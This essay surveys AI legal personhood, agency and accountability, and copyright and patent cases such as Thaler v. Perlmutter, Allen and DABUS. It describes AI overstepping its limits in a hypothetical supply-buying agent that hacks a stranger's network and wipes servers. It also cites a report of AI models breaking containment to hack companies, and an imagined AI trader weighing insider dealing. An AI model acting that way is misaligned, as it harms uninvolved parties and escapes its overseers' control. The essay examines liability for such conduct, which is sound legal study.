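# AI as author, inventor, agent and legal person, and who answers for what it does

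## What the law means by a person, and what accountability requires

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. Human beings are natural persons. Companies, universities and states are juridical persons, and legislators have extended legal personhood to a few more unusual things, such as a river in New Zealand. Litigants have asked courts and government offices to treat artificial intelligence (AI) systems as authors and inventors, and businesses now use AI systems to make deals. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, reported that no court had yet made an AI system a legal person. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* lists Idaho, Utah and North Dakota among the American states that have passed laws against AI personhood. These decisions affect who pays and who takes the blame when an AI system causes a loss.

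Suppose a small firm rents an AI agent (software that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction) to buy office supplies. The agent agrees to pay a wholesaler five times the going price. While looking for a better offer, it breaks into the network of a company that has never dealt with the firm and wipes several servers. The wholesaler wants its money, and the other company wants its servers repaired. The firm thinks the agent's developer should bear both losses.

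The break-in is plausible. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken containment and hacked other companies, and found no clear legal answer on who was liable.

The agent cannot sue or be sued. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that existing US law does not hold such software responsible, even when it negotiates terms and moves money without human help. That leaves the firm and the developer as possible defendants. According to Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), Deborah DeMott, the sole Reporter for the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, regards an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) compares it to a pen, whose slips bind the writer.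 On that view, the firm owes the wholesaler the price. The stranger's claim is harder, because it must show that the firm or the developer was at fault, or find a rule that makes one of them pay without fault.

If a legislature declared the agent a legal person, the stranger could sue it and win, but would collect nothing from an agent that owned nothing. Being sued and owning property are different legal capacities, and a legislature can grant one without the other.

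### A bundle of capacities

Lawyers use "right" for several things, which the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld distinguished in 1913. A right in the strict sense, or claim-right, always corresponds to someone else's duty. The stranger's right that the firm keep out of the stranger's network is the same legal relation as the firm's duty to keep out. A liberty is only the absence of a duty. In *Legal Personhood* (2023), Kurki gives the example of a woman who looks at her neighbour's garden from her house. She is free to look, but the neighbour owes her no view and may put up a tall fence.

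Hohfeld also described powers, which are abilities to change legal relations. A firm that authorises an employee to buy supplies gives that employee a power to create debts for the firm, and the firm has a matching liability, meaning it is exposed to those debts. An immunity is freedom from someone else's power. These pairs are useful for analysing the AI agent because each position has a counterpart that another party must hold. If the stranger has a claim-right, somebody bears the matching duty, and if the agent cannot bear duties, it must fall on one of the people or companies around it.

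The usual definition of a legal person is anything that has rights or duties. Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, thinks this is too broad. Animal-welfare statutes protect animals in ways that plausibly amount to rights, and slaves in the American South before the Civil War could appeal against criminal convictions, yet lawyers class both as non-persons. A stricter definition, requiring both rights and duties, has the awkward result of excluding infants.

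Kurki's alternative, developed in *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), treats personhood as a bundle of separable "incidents", much as many property lawyers treat ownership. Some are passive, in that the holder need not do anything:

- protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity
- the ability to own property and to benefit from contracts
- freedom from being someone else's property
- standing (the entitlement to bring a claim before a court), recognition as the victim of a crime, and the capacity to suffer harm that the law will compensate

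The active incidents are being able to exercise all this without a representative, for instance by signing a contract, and being legally responsible for what one does. No single incident is essential. Something counts as a legal person when it holds enough of them, and the boundary is vague.

The contents of the bundle differ widely between infants and companies. The table compares both with present-day AI systems on five capacities.

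| Capacity | Infant | Company | AI system today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own property | Yes | Yes | No |
| Make contracts | Only through a guardian | Yes, through the people who run it | Not for itself |
| Bring a lawsuit | Only through a representative | Yes | No |
| Answer in court for harm | Generally not | Yes | No |
| Undergo criminal punishment | No | In many countries, chiefly by fines | No |

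An infant who inherits a house may owe property tax on it, but the guardian has to pay it out of the infant's property. Kurki concludes that the guardian, rather than the infant, bears the duty. Children gain active capacities gradually. In Finland, a child's custodians choose the child's religious affiliation until the age of 12, and from then on they need the child's written consent. At 15 the child may join or leave a religious community with the custodians' consent, and an adult may do so without anyone's consent.

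A company has most of the active capacities from its first day but lacks any that depend on having a body or a soul. Medieval church lawyers drew the same distinction for monasteries. Monks could not own property, so their monasteries owned it instead. Pope Innocent IV declared monasteries fictional persons, which could hold assets but had no souls, so the Church could not excommunicate them.

A Virginia statute provides that a delivery robot on a pavement has the rights and responsibilities of a pedestrian. Under the bundle theory, if any right or duty is enough to make a legal person, Virginia has arguably created thousands of them. Kurki reads the wording as shorthand for a set of traffic rules, and points out that a driver who crushed one of these robots would presumably compensate its owner, not the robot. That seems the better reading, particularly as the same code refers to the rights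 of electric bicycles.

Kurki's theory replaces the older definition's fairly clear line with a judgment about how much is enough. Raffael Fasel, a critic, has proposed the simpler repair of defining legal persons as holders of fundamental rights. The vagueness hardly matters to the wholesaler and the stranger, who need to know whether the agent can contract, own property and answer a lawsuit, and can let others decide whether to call it a legal person.

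Scholars also disagree about how far a legislature can go in granting legal personhood. David Gunkel and Jordan Wales hold that an AI system becomes a legal person whenever some legal authority decides that it is one. Kurki replies that there must be some limits, because a statute making a particular sip of coffee a legal person would be hard even to understand. Kurki would confine the status mainly to sentient beings and organised groups, with AI systems as a possible third case.

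### Legal persons, moral patients and two kinds of agent

A moral patient is a being whose interests count for their own sake. A moral agent is one that can act on moral reasons and so can deserve blame. Neither is the same as a legal person. A dog is a moral patient on most views, but it is not a moral agent, nor is it a legal person in typical Western systems. An infant is a moral patient and a legal person, but not a moral agent. A company is a legal person, but philosophers disagree over whether it can deserve blame apart from the people in it.

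The engineering term "AI agent" describes how software works and doesn't settle questions of legal personhood or accountability. A legal agent is someone who can bind another party, the principal, by acting on the principal's behalf. According to Mik, DeMott complains that scholars and regulators move from the engineering term to the legal one without checking whether the requirements of an agency relationship are met. Chesterman warns of a similar shift towards moral agency, in which people who meet a machine that behaves socially credit it with a moral character. Neil Richards and William Smart named this the "android fallacy".

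Legal capacities can require less of their holder than moral ones do. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, a chapter of the 2019 book, Kurki argues that an AI system could make contracts without any inner experience of what a contract is. The other party only needs to be able to rely on the system to adjust its behaviour to the contracts it signs. So a system might be fit to trade even if no one could wrong it or blame it.

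The interest and will theories of rights set different conditions for holding a right. Under the interest theory, someone holds a right when another's duty serves their interests, so infants and animals can hold rights. Under the will theory, the holder must be able to enforce or waive the duty. An AI system that decides whether to collect a debt could meet the will theory's condition without having any welfare, whereas an infant has welfare but cannot enforce or waive a duty.

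### What accountability consists of

To hold someone accountable is to do some or all of four things: obtain an explanation, secure compensation, deter a repetition, and punish.

The stranger will want to know how the agent got in and what it was trying to do. The agent may be able to generate an account of its own conduct, but the firm and the developer hold the logs, instructions and code needed to check it. A duty to explain is therefore of little use unless it falls on them. Chesterman likewise recommends traceable code and strict duties of oversight, along with financial security for potential harm.

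Kurki notes that an AI system could not pay damages unless it could own property. Kalantry adds that even if the system were well funded, it would be less worth suing than its developer, which will have more money than it has set aside for the system. Insurance or a no-fault fund could also cover the server repairs, and either would compensate the stranger without determining who did wrong.

Deterrence works on any actor that can foresee a sanction and change its behaviour. Kurki imagines an AI trader that considers insider dealing, weighs the profit against the fine and the chance of detection, and picks the option with the highest expected value. A larger fine would lower the expected value of insider dealing. The threat of shutdown could also deter such a system, even if it did not care about its own survival, as long as shutdown would frustrate its goal. This reasoning holds for systems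 that forecast sanctions and act on the forecast. With other systems, a penalty can change only the behaviour of the people who build and deploy them, and Kalantry expects developers shielded from liability to take more risks. A fine on the office-supplies agent would fall on the firm anyway if the firm refilled the agent's account.

Punishment combines a sanction with blame. Kurki accepts that AI systems may not be fitting objects of retribution, and defends sanctions such as reprogramming or destruction only as deterrents. Sometimes no human meets the usual conditions for blame or liability either, which is called a responsibility gap. Deleting the agent would stop that copy from breaking into anything else, but the stranger would still have to pay for repairs and would know no more about what had happened.

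### Two grounds for legal status

Chesterman sorts the arguments for legal personality into inherent and instrumental ones. Inherent arguments are that an entity has interests or moral worth that the law ought to recognise. Instrumental arguments are that treating it as a person is convenient for everyone else. Jessica Berg's test for juridical persons, which Kalantry adopts, has the same two parts: whether the entity has morally relevant interests, such as an interest in not suffering, and whether its personhood would benefit natural persons and society. Companies qualify under the second part. The law professor Michael Froomkin told SAN that "it's convenient to treat a corporation as a person" for purposes such as making contracts and owning property.

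The reason for granting an AI system legal personhood affects which rights and duties it should have. If the reason is concern for the system's own welfare, it would need protection against destruction or mistreatment, and perhaps nothing more, which would put it in roughly the same legal position as an infant. If the aim is to simplify commerce or lawsuits, it would need to be able to own property, make contracts and be held liable. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes different packages of rights and responsibilities for different kinds of AI system.

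Neither ground has persuaded Chesterman or Kalantry so far. Kalantry finds that current AI systems are not sentient and have no morally relevant interests. Others dispute how to judge such things, and some philosophers hold that people will at some point owe duties to machines. The main instrumental worry is that manufacturers would send victims to sue a machine with no money. Limited liability, the rule that a company's owners lose no more than they invested, creates a similar problem. Chesterman holds that most states could grant AI systems legal personality, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) sees more advantages in personality, including the ability to own property, sign contracts and appear in court. It also observes that lawmakers could choose which rights and duties to attach. A legislature could therefore require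 assets or insurance, which would partly address the worry about victims going unpaid, though it would still have to decide how much is enough for harms nobody has yet seen.

Author, inventor and legal agent are narrower roles than legal person, and lawmakers can grant or refuse each of them separately. Under Roman law, a slave was property and not a legal person, yet he could make binding deals. His owner could let him run a business with a fund called a *peculium*, and the owner was liable for the slave's debts up to the value of that fund. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act validates contracts that software makes for its users, but does not make the software a person. Similarly, if a patent office refused to register an AI system as an inventor, that would not decide whether the system could own a bank account.

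## Author: copyright in works that no human made

In American law, copyright arises as soon as someone creates an original work, and it belongs at first to the author. The owner can stop others from copying the work or charge them for permission. If a work has no legal author, nobody owns a copyright in it and anyone may copy it. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an author must be human. A picture that an AI system produces by itself therefore has no copyright.

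Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built the system that made the picture in that case and named it the Creativity Machine. He called the picture *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and applied to the US Copyright Office to register it. Judge Patricia Millett's opinion in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) dates the application to 19 May 2019, though Thaler's petition to the Supreme Court gives 3 November 2018. On the form, Thaler named the Creativity Machine as the author and himself as the owner, and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". He wanted the Office to accept that a machine could be an author and that he owned the copyright in its work.

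The Office refused to register the picture in August 2019 because no human had created it. Thaler twice asked it to reconsider. Both times he agreed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship", but argued that neither the Copyright Act nor the Constitution required it. The Office's Review Board issued the final refusal in February 2022. Thaler sued and lost, first in federal district court in August 2023 and then at the D.C. Circuit in March 2025.

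Thaler then asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyer, Ryan Abbott, asked whether copyright can cover AI output without a "direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* shows that the government at first waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response. In *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) narrowed the question to whether the Copyright Office could refuse to register an image for which the applicant had identified no human author. In *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case*, Crouch (2026) considers this rewording strategic because it ties the case to its unusual facts and leaves open the harder questions about people who create with AI. The Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026.

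The Supreme Court's denial of review ended Thaler's attempt to register the picture on this application, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling still binds the federal district court in Washington. The denial sets no precedent and does not mean that the justices agreed with the ruling. Appeals courts elsewhere may still decide the question for themselves, though none has so far sided with Thaler. The Seventh Circuit held in 2011 that authors must be human, and the Ninth Circuit has rejected a claim of authorship by celestial beings and, in *Naruto v. Slater*, a claim on behalf of a monkey.

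The D.C. Circuit also left open whether the Constitution requires an author to be human. The Constitution lets Congress grant exclusive rights to "Authors", and the Copyright Office argued that this word means human beings. If the court had agreed, Congress could not have used that power to give copyright to machine-made works. Because the court relied on the statute alone, Congress can still try to do so.

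### How the court read the statute

The Copyright Act of 1976 has no definition of "author". Millett worked out the meaning from what other provisions take for granted about authors:

- **Ownership.** Copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so an author must be able to own property. A machine cannot.
- **Duration.** Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and a machine has no life to measure.
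- **Heirs.** Authors can cancel some transfers of their copyright after a period of years. When an author dies, the right to cancel passes to the surviving spouse, children or grandchildren, and a machine has none.
- **Signature.** An owner who transfers a copyright must sign a document. A machine has no signature and no legal capacity to provide one.

Millett added that the Act protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality or domicile, and that joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. Machines have no nationality, domicile or intentions. The Act mentions machines only as tools, which their owners can have repaired.

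Each of these premises is weak by itself, as Millett accepted. An author need not have children, and authors have not always needed to be able to own property. Nineteenth-century married women wrote books that qualified for copyright while the law barred them from owning the copyright. In 1892 the Supreme Court recognised one of them, a Mrs Terhune, as an author. The argument rests on the provisions taken together, which fit human beings but not machines.

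Two of the premises, ownership and signature, also depend on the current legal status of AI systems, and would no longer hold if Congress gave an AI system the capacity to own property and sign documents. The rules on duration and heirs would still fit awkwardly, but Congress has dealt with similar problems before. When a company counts as the author, copyright lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first, and nobody inherits a right to cancel transfers. The provisions are good evidence that Congress had human authors in mind in 1976, but much weaker evidence that copyright for a machine's work would be unworkable.

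Millett also argued from history. The Copyright Office had told Congress in 1966 that the crucial question about computer-made works was whether a human was basically the author, and in 1973 the Office adopted an explicit rule that works must originate with a human. A commission that Congress set up in 1974 later compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter, calling it "an inert instrument". When Congress reuses a word with a settled meaning, courts presume that it intends that meaning.

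Thaler's side disputes the presumption. Abbott (2026), in *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, pointed out that the Supreme Court refused in 1989 to read meaning into the same Act's silence about the word "employee". He also cited its 2024 ruling that courts need not defer to agencies' interpretations of statutes. That ruling does not quite answer the argument, which is about what Congress understood by a word, not whether courts should defer to an agency. But "settled" seems too strong, since the 1966 report itself described the questions of authorship as difficult and still emerging, and the commission published its conclusion two years after the Act passed. The commission also assumed that a computer does only what someone directs it to do, which is hard to apply to a system whose user cannot predict the picture.

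Thaler also argued that refusing copyright would discourage people from building and using creative AI. The D.C. Circuit replied that machines do not respond to economic incentives, and that people can still claim copyright in what they make with a machine's help. It left any wider reform to Congress, which it said would have time to act if humans ever built something like Data, the android in *Star Trek*. The court's reply covers people who contribute creatively, but not someone who only pays to run the system. Whether that investment deserves a copyright is a question of policy.

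### Companies that count as authors

Companies, like machines, have no lifespans or children, yet American law has treated them as authors for over a century. If an employee writes a manual as part of the job, the manual is a "work made for hire", and the employer "is considered the author". Thaler argued that the Copyright Act therefore already allows non-human authors.

Millett relied on the word "considered". If Congress had thought of companies as authors in the ordinary sense, she reasoned, it would have written that employers "are" the author. On her reading, Congress was careful never to use "author" by itself for anything non-human. A human being creates the manual, and the law instantly transfers the authorship to the employer. Lawyers call such a rule attribution, because it treats one party's act or work as another's.

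The Act's definitions make that last claim doubtful. Abbott noted that a published work can qualify as a "United States work" if all its authors are "legal entities" with headquarters in the country. This definition plainly uses "author" for organisations, and Millett's opinion does not discuss it. But it does little to show that the Creativity Machine can be an author, because the machine is not a legal entity and the natural examples of such authors are companies that count as authors of their employees' work. Abbott also relied on the definition of an anonymous work as one "of which no natural person is identified as author", but that fits a work whose human author withholds a name at least as well as it fits one made by a machine.

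Thaler tried to use the same rule himself, claiming that the Creativity Machine was his employee and that he was therefore the author of what it made. The Review Board replied that he and the machine had no contract. The district court held that the machine never had a copyright that could pass to an employer. The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument because the Act protects only "works of authorship", which a human must initially create even when an employer ends up with the rights.

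Abbott also relied on the property doctrine of accession, under which the owner of a thing generally owns what it produces, so the owner of a cow owns its calf. Sauer and colleagues answered that owning the machine might entitle Thaler to the physical copies it makes, but that the Act separates ownership of an object from ownership of the copyright in it. The answer is convincing, since buying a painting does not give the buyer the right to print posters of it.

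### The argument Thaler made too late

Thaler could have claimed from the start that he was the author, because he had built the machine and used it to make the picture. He first made that claim in the district court, saying he had "provided instructions and directed his AI". The judge refused to consider it because it contradicted what Thaler had told the Copyright Office. His opening brief on appeal disputed this in one sentence, which the D.C. Circuit held was not enough to preserve the argument.

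Abbott maintains that Thaler never gave up the point. Thaler had told the Office that he was the system's user and programmer, and had disclaimed only "traditional" authorship. The Review Board took him to mean that no human had made any creative contribution. That goes somewhat further than his words, but he has little ground for complaint, since he named the machine as sole author and said that it worked autonomously.

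No court in the case decided whether a person who builds and runs such a system is the author of its output. For this reason Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary that welcomed the ruling, expects the requirement of a human author to have little practical effect. Almost everyone who applies to register an AI-assisted work will name a human author, and the Copyright Office will then have to decide how much that person contributed.

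### A picture reached by hundreds of prompts

Jason Allen used Midjourney, a commercial image generator, to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize in the Colorado State Fair's art competition in 2022. Allen told the Office that he had entered revisions and text prompts at least 624 times. His instructions covered the picture's genre, tone and colours, how lifelike it should look and which period it should evoke. The Office refused to register the picture in September 2023. Earlier that year it had also refused protection for the images in *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book whose creator had used hundreds or thousands of prompts to get the images she wanted.

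Under the U.S. Copyright Office's March 2023 guidance, registration depends on how much creative control the human had over the work's expression. An applicant can register a creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated material, but must disclaim the generated parts. The Office received more than 10,000 public comments before publishing *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), which concluded that, with the technology of the time, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output. The Office does not object to AI as such, and between March 2023 and January 2025 it registered hundreds of works that included AI-generated material.

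Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea. A prompt asking for opera singers in a vast hall, lit from behind, states an idea, and the model determines where each figure stands and how the light falls. In a 1989 dispute over a sculpture, the Supreme Court said that the author is generally the person who turns an idea into a fixed, tangible form. A painter still makes the painting even if the client works hard on it and sends 624 notes.

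Allen compares his use of Midjourney to using a camera, and the history of photography gives him some support. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph because it expressed the photographer's own conception, rejecting the objection that a camera merely records what is in front of it. Later courts have also protected works that owe something to luck. A person can earn copyright by being in the right place at the right time, and an appeals court said in 1951 that a copyist startled by thunder may adopt the resulting slip as an original variation. If so, it is hard to see why Allen could not adopt an image he had not fully foreseen.

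The number of prompts matters less than either comparison suggests. The Supreme Court has held that copyright rewards originality rather than effort, so Allen's 624 attempts are not enough to earn him a copyright, and a user who wrote a single very detailed prompt should not be denied one for making only one attempt. It would be better to ask which features of the finished picture come from the user's choices. If the same prompt produces a different composition each time, the user has not determined the composition, though choosing one result from many may still count toward authorship. Photographers often get a narrow copyright that covers their framing and timing but not the scene. A similarly narrow copyright in what Allen specified and selected would be more natural than protecting the whole image or none of it.

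Allen sued in the federal court in Colorado, and in August 2025 he asked the judge to rule in his favour without a trial. In its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 16 January, the U.S. Copyright Office asked for the opposite ruling. According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, the Office argues that Allen is claiming authorship of expression that Midjourney created. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, which follows the filings, still listed no decision in August 2026. A decision would affect far more works than the decision in Thaler's case did, because few people want to name their software as the author.

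### The British and Chinese rules

British copyright law covers works that have no human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the human or company that made "the arrangements necessary" for its creation. For generative AI, according to RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, this will usually be whoever enters the prompts. Copyright in such a work lasts 50 years from the year it was made, regardless of anyone's lifespan.

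Section 9(3) shows that a legislature can deal with the gaps that troubled the D.C. Circuit without making a machine a legal person. It might have given Thaler the copyright he wanted, since he had made the arrangements. But copyright requires originality, which courts usually look for in an author's creative choices, and a work with no human author contains none. It can also be unclear who made the arrangements, because the work depended on both the developer who trained the model and the customer who prompted it.

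The provision may not survive. The UK Government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 18 March, after a public consultation. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), the government would prefer to end copyright in computer-generated works that have no human author and keep it for AI-assisted works to which a human has contributed creatively. SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* reports that the government found minimal evidence that anyone relies on the existing protection, or that the protection affects creativity and innovation. The government has not yet decided to act, and Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) describes removal as likely but deferred while the government monitors developments. If Parliament repeals the provision, Britain will have moved close to the American rule, and its courts will have to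 decide how much human contribution is enough for copyright.

Chinese courts have been more willing to treat prompting as authorship. In *Li v. Liu*, decided by the Beijing Internet Court in November 2023, Li had made an image of a young woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Liu had used it online without permission. The court found that Li's choice of prompts and settings, and his adjustments after seeing early results, made the image an original work and Li its author. It also held that the model could not be an author, because Chinese law allows only human beings and organisations to be authors.

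Abbott cites a later Chinese ruling, reported in March 2025, as proof that other countries protect AI-generated works and that Americans are at a disadvantage. The comparison helps Allen more than Thaler, because the court in *Li v. Liu* credited the user for the kind of choices that Thaler told the Copyright Office nobody had made. The IPKat blog observed in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* that Chinese law, like American law, has no specific provision for AI-generated works, although courts have found copyright in some of them.

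Chinese judges have since asked claimants for evidence of their creative process. A court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect images of children's chairs because the designer, who had used Midjourney, could not produce records of how the images came about. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claim from a user who had recreated the prompting process afterwards instead of supplying the original records. The Chinese position is closer to the American one than *Li v. Liu* alone suggests. Both countries look for human creative choices, but Chinese courts will accept prompts and settings as evidence of them, while the Copyright Office regards prompts alone as insufficient.

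### Why an applicant might hide the AI's part

Thaler told the Copyright Office how he had made his picture, and the Office refused to register it. Abbott says the picture would undoubtedly have qualified if Thaler had made it without a computer. An applicant with a similar image could leave the software off the form and claim to have drawn it. The Office would see a plausible picture and a human name, and would have little reason to object.

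The false claim would bring legal advantages. American owners generally have to apply for registration before they can sue for infringement, and a certificate can serve as initial evidence that the copyright is valid, so the other side has to disprove it. Companies can avoid the question of human authorship even more easily because, according to Abbott, the Office does not require them to disclose what any human contributed when they register a work made for hire.

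An applicant who knowingly makes a false statement of an important fact on the application commits a crime and can be fined up to $2,500. A court can also disregard a registration if the applicant knew that the information was wrong and the truth would have led the Office to refuse it. But the Supreme Court held in 2022 that an honest mistake about the law can excuse an inaccurate application. An applicant can plausibly claim such a mistake when the line between assistance and authorship is as uncertain as it was for Allen.

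Hiding that AI made a work is riskier in a lawsuit, because the defendant can demand drafts, files and account records. A false claim of human authorship is worth most when no one sues. For example, a business that receives a letter demanding payment for an image may well pay a modest fee rather than investigate how the sender made it.

Other rules change these incentives without removing them. The Chinese demand for records gives users a reason to document their work with AI openly, but also to exaggerate their own part. Under section 9(3), a British user can admit that a computer generated the whole work and still own the copyright. The user would still gain by claiming to have made the work personally, because the copyright would then last for the user's life plus 70 years, rather than 50 years in total.

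## Inventor: the DABUS patent applications

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the date of the application. In return, the owner must publish an explanation of how the invention works. Companies own most patents, but in most countries only a human can be an inventor. Under patent law, an employee who invents something at work is still the inventor, though ownership passes to the employer. American copyright law treats the employer as the author of what employees create as part of their jobs.

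The inventor is the person who came up with the invention, a step that American courts call conception. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) follows the courts in defining conception as the formation in the inventor's mind of "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be clear enough for someone with ordinary skill to make the invention without extensive research, so a goal or a research plan is not enough. If a chemist works out the structure of a new drug and a way to make it, the chemist has conceived the drug, not the company that paid for the laboratory.

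Naming the inventor matters because ownership starts with the inventor. Under the UK Patents Act 1977, a patent can go to the inventor, someone with a better claim (such as the inventor's employer), or someone who has taken over the rights of either, "and to no other person". The European Patent Convention gives the right to the inventor or the inventor's "successor in title", someone who has acquired the inventor's right. If an invention has no inventor, nobody has a right that they can pass to someone else.

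Stephen Thaler, who also tried to register a machine as an author in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, came up against this rule with an AI system called DABUS. In late 2018 he filed two patent applications in Britain. One was for a food or drink container whose wall has a pattern of pits and bulges, so that containers lock together and are easier to grip. The other was for a light that flashes in a distinctive pattern to attract attention in an emergency. According to the Artificial Inventor Project, which is behind the test cases, the applications eventually reached 18 jurisdictions. Thaler's argument had four steps:

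1. DABUS devised the container and the light by itself.
2. Whatever devises an invention is its inventor, so DABUS is the inventor.
3. Thaler owns DABUS.
4. The owner of a thing owns what it produces, so Thaler owns the inventions and can patent them.

Thaler wanted DABUS to be named as the inventor, but he wanted to own the patent himself. He told the European Patent Office (EPO) that machines "do not have legal personality or independent rights and cannot own property".

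The British and American courts assumed that DABUS had devised the inventions, as Thaler said, and asked what followed in law. They did not test his account, so their rulings are not evidence that a machine invented the container.

### Why "individual" decided the American case

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), Judge Stark of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit rejected the inference that whatever devises an invention is its inventor. Since 2011 the Patent Act has defined an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered something. The Act does not define "individual", but the Supreme Court held in 2012 that the word means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. Stark found no such indication. The Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", never "itself", and requires inventors to swear that they believe themselves to be the original inventor. Thaler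 had made that statement on DABUS's behalf and had filed a document purporting to transfer DABUS's rights to himself.

Thaler pointed out that the Act offers a patent to "whoever" invents something useful, and that it forbids refusing a patent because of how someone made the invention. Stark replied that the first provision is subject to the Act's definition of an inventor, and that the second concerns whether an invention is obvious. Both replies are sound, and Stark had a stronger basis for his ruling than the D.C. Circuit had in the copyright case, because he had a definition to apply.

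The Federal Circuit did not need to decide whether owning DABUS would have entitled Thaler to a patent. It also left open whether people who invent with an AI system's help can patent their inventions. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023.

### Owning the machine and owning its inventions

In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that an inventor must be a natural person. The 1977 Act defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, and Lord Kitchin, writing for the court, read "deviser" in its ordinary sense, as a person who devises something. That was enough to defeat the applications, but he also considered ownership.

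Thaler relied for the last step of his argument on accession, the doctrine that the owner of a cow also owns its calf, which he also tried in the copyright case. Kitchin answered that Thaler still needed an inventor through whom to claim, and had none. He added that accession applies to physical property that comes from other physical property, whereas an invention is a concept for a device or method.

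The Artificial Inventor Project cites mined bitcoin and business goodwill, which belong to the owner of the computer or business although neither is physical. These examples weaken Kitchin's distinction between physical and other property. They don't help Thaler with the statute, because only the Act creates the right to a patent, and it lists everyone who can have that right. Accession would also work badly outside Thaler's case. He owned, built, trained and used DABUS, so no one else had a rival claim to its output. If drug companies rented a model from its developer, accession might give the developer every drug they found with it, unless their contracts provided otherwise.

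One British judge, Lord Justice Birss, would have let the applications proceed. In the Court of Appeal in 2021, he agreed that a machine could not be an inventor but thought Thaler had done what the Act required. In his view, Thaler had honestly stated who he believed had devised the inventions and why he claimed the right to them, and the patent office did not have to check. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys supported this view. The UK Supreme Court accepted that the office need not investigate a plausible statement of fact, but Thaler's statements could not have entitled him to a patent even if every fact in them was true.

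Kitchin added that if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a sophisticated tool, the outcome "might well have been different". Thaler was already trying this approach in Europe.

### Naming a human and crediting the machine

The European Patent Office (EPO) had refused the original applications for reasons close to the British ones. In *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021), the EPO's Legal Board of Appeal held that an inventor must be a person with legal capacity. As a fallback, Thaler named no inventor and claimed the right to the patent as DABUS's owner and creator. The Board had some sympathy with naming no inventor, since the duty to name one exists to protect inventors and arguably has no purpose where there is no human inventor. But Thaler still had to explain where his own right came from, and he could not be DABUS's successor because DABUS never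 had a right to pass on.

The Board acknowledged that, as a result, an invention might meet every test of patentability and still belong to nobody. It left that problem to lawmakers and said it knew of no case law preventing a machine's owner or user from naming himself as inventor.

Thaler then filed a divisional application, one split off from an earlier application. On the form, he named himself as the inventor of the container, but he attached an addendum stating that DABUS had conceived it independently and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". On 5 February 2026, a Technical Board of Appeal of the European Patent Office refused the application because the form and the addendum contradicted each other (*T 0528/25 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)*). The Board rejected softer wording, which said that Thaler had "caused" DABUS to conceive the invention, for the same reason.

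In January 2026, shortly before the hearing, Thaler offered a form with only his own name on it. The Board refused to consider it because he could have filed it much earlier. The examiners had twice invited him to make a new request, and he had declined. The law firm CMS concludes in *DABUS at the European Patent Office* that applicants must name a human inventor without any commentary that contradicts the name. In May, the blog Just Patent Law (2026) reported that Thaler had already filed another divisional application.

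The Technical Board also reasoned about inventions developed with AI more generally. Using an AI system always requires some human input, it said, so an applicant can in principle identify a human whose causal contribution makes them the inventor. It declined to decide how large that contribution must be. This reasoning closes the gap that the Legal Board had noticed, but it assumes that even the smallest human input could qualify as inventing.

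German and Swiss courts have gone further. The German Federal Court of Justice held in June 2024 that an inventor must be human, but that a human contribution of any type or intensity is enough if it significantly influenced the overall success. The court accepted a form that named Thaler and added that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. A Swiss court accepted him as inventor in June 2025 because he had at least been involved in providing data and training DABUS, and had recognised that its output was a patentable invention. The High Court in London rejected a similar attempt in September 2025, finding that Thaler's addendum made the form obviously defective.

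German and Swiss law therefore let Thaler do most of what he wanted, but with himself named as the inventor. A machine cannot be an inventor under either decision.

### South Africa, Australia and India

South Africa granted a patent in 2021 that lists DABUS as inventor and Thaler as owner. The South African office checks an application's formalities, including the naming of an inventor, but does not examine whether the invention is new or inventive. The grant is a real exception because the office accepted a machine as inventor, but it is a weak precedent because no court interpreted the law. When Thaler cited it in the United States, the Federal Circuit answered that the foreign office "was not interpreting our Patent Act".

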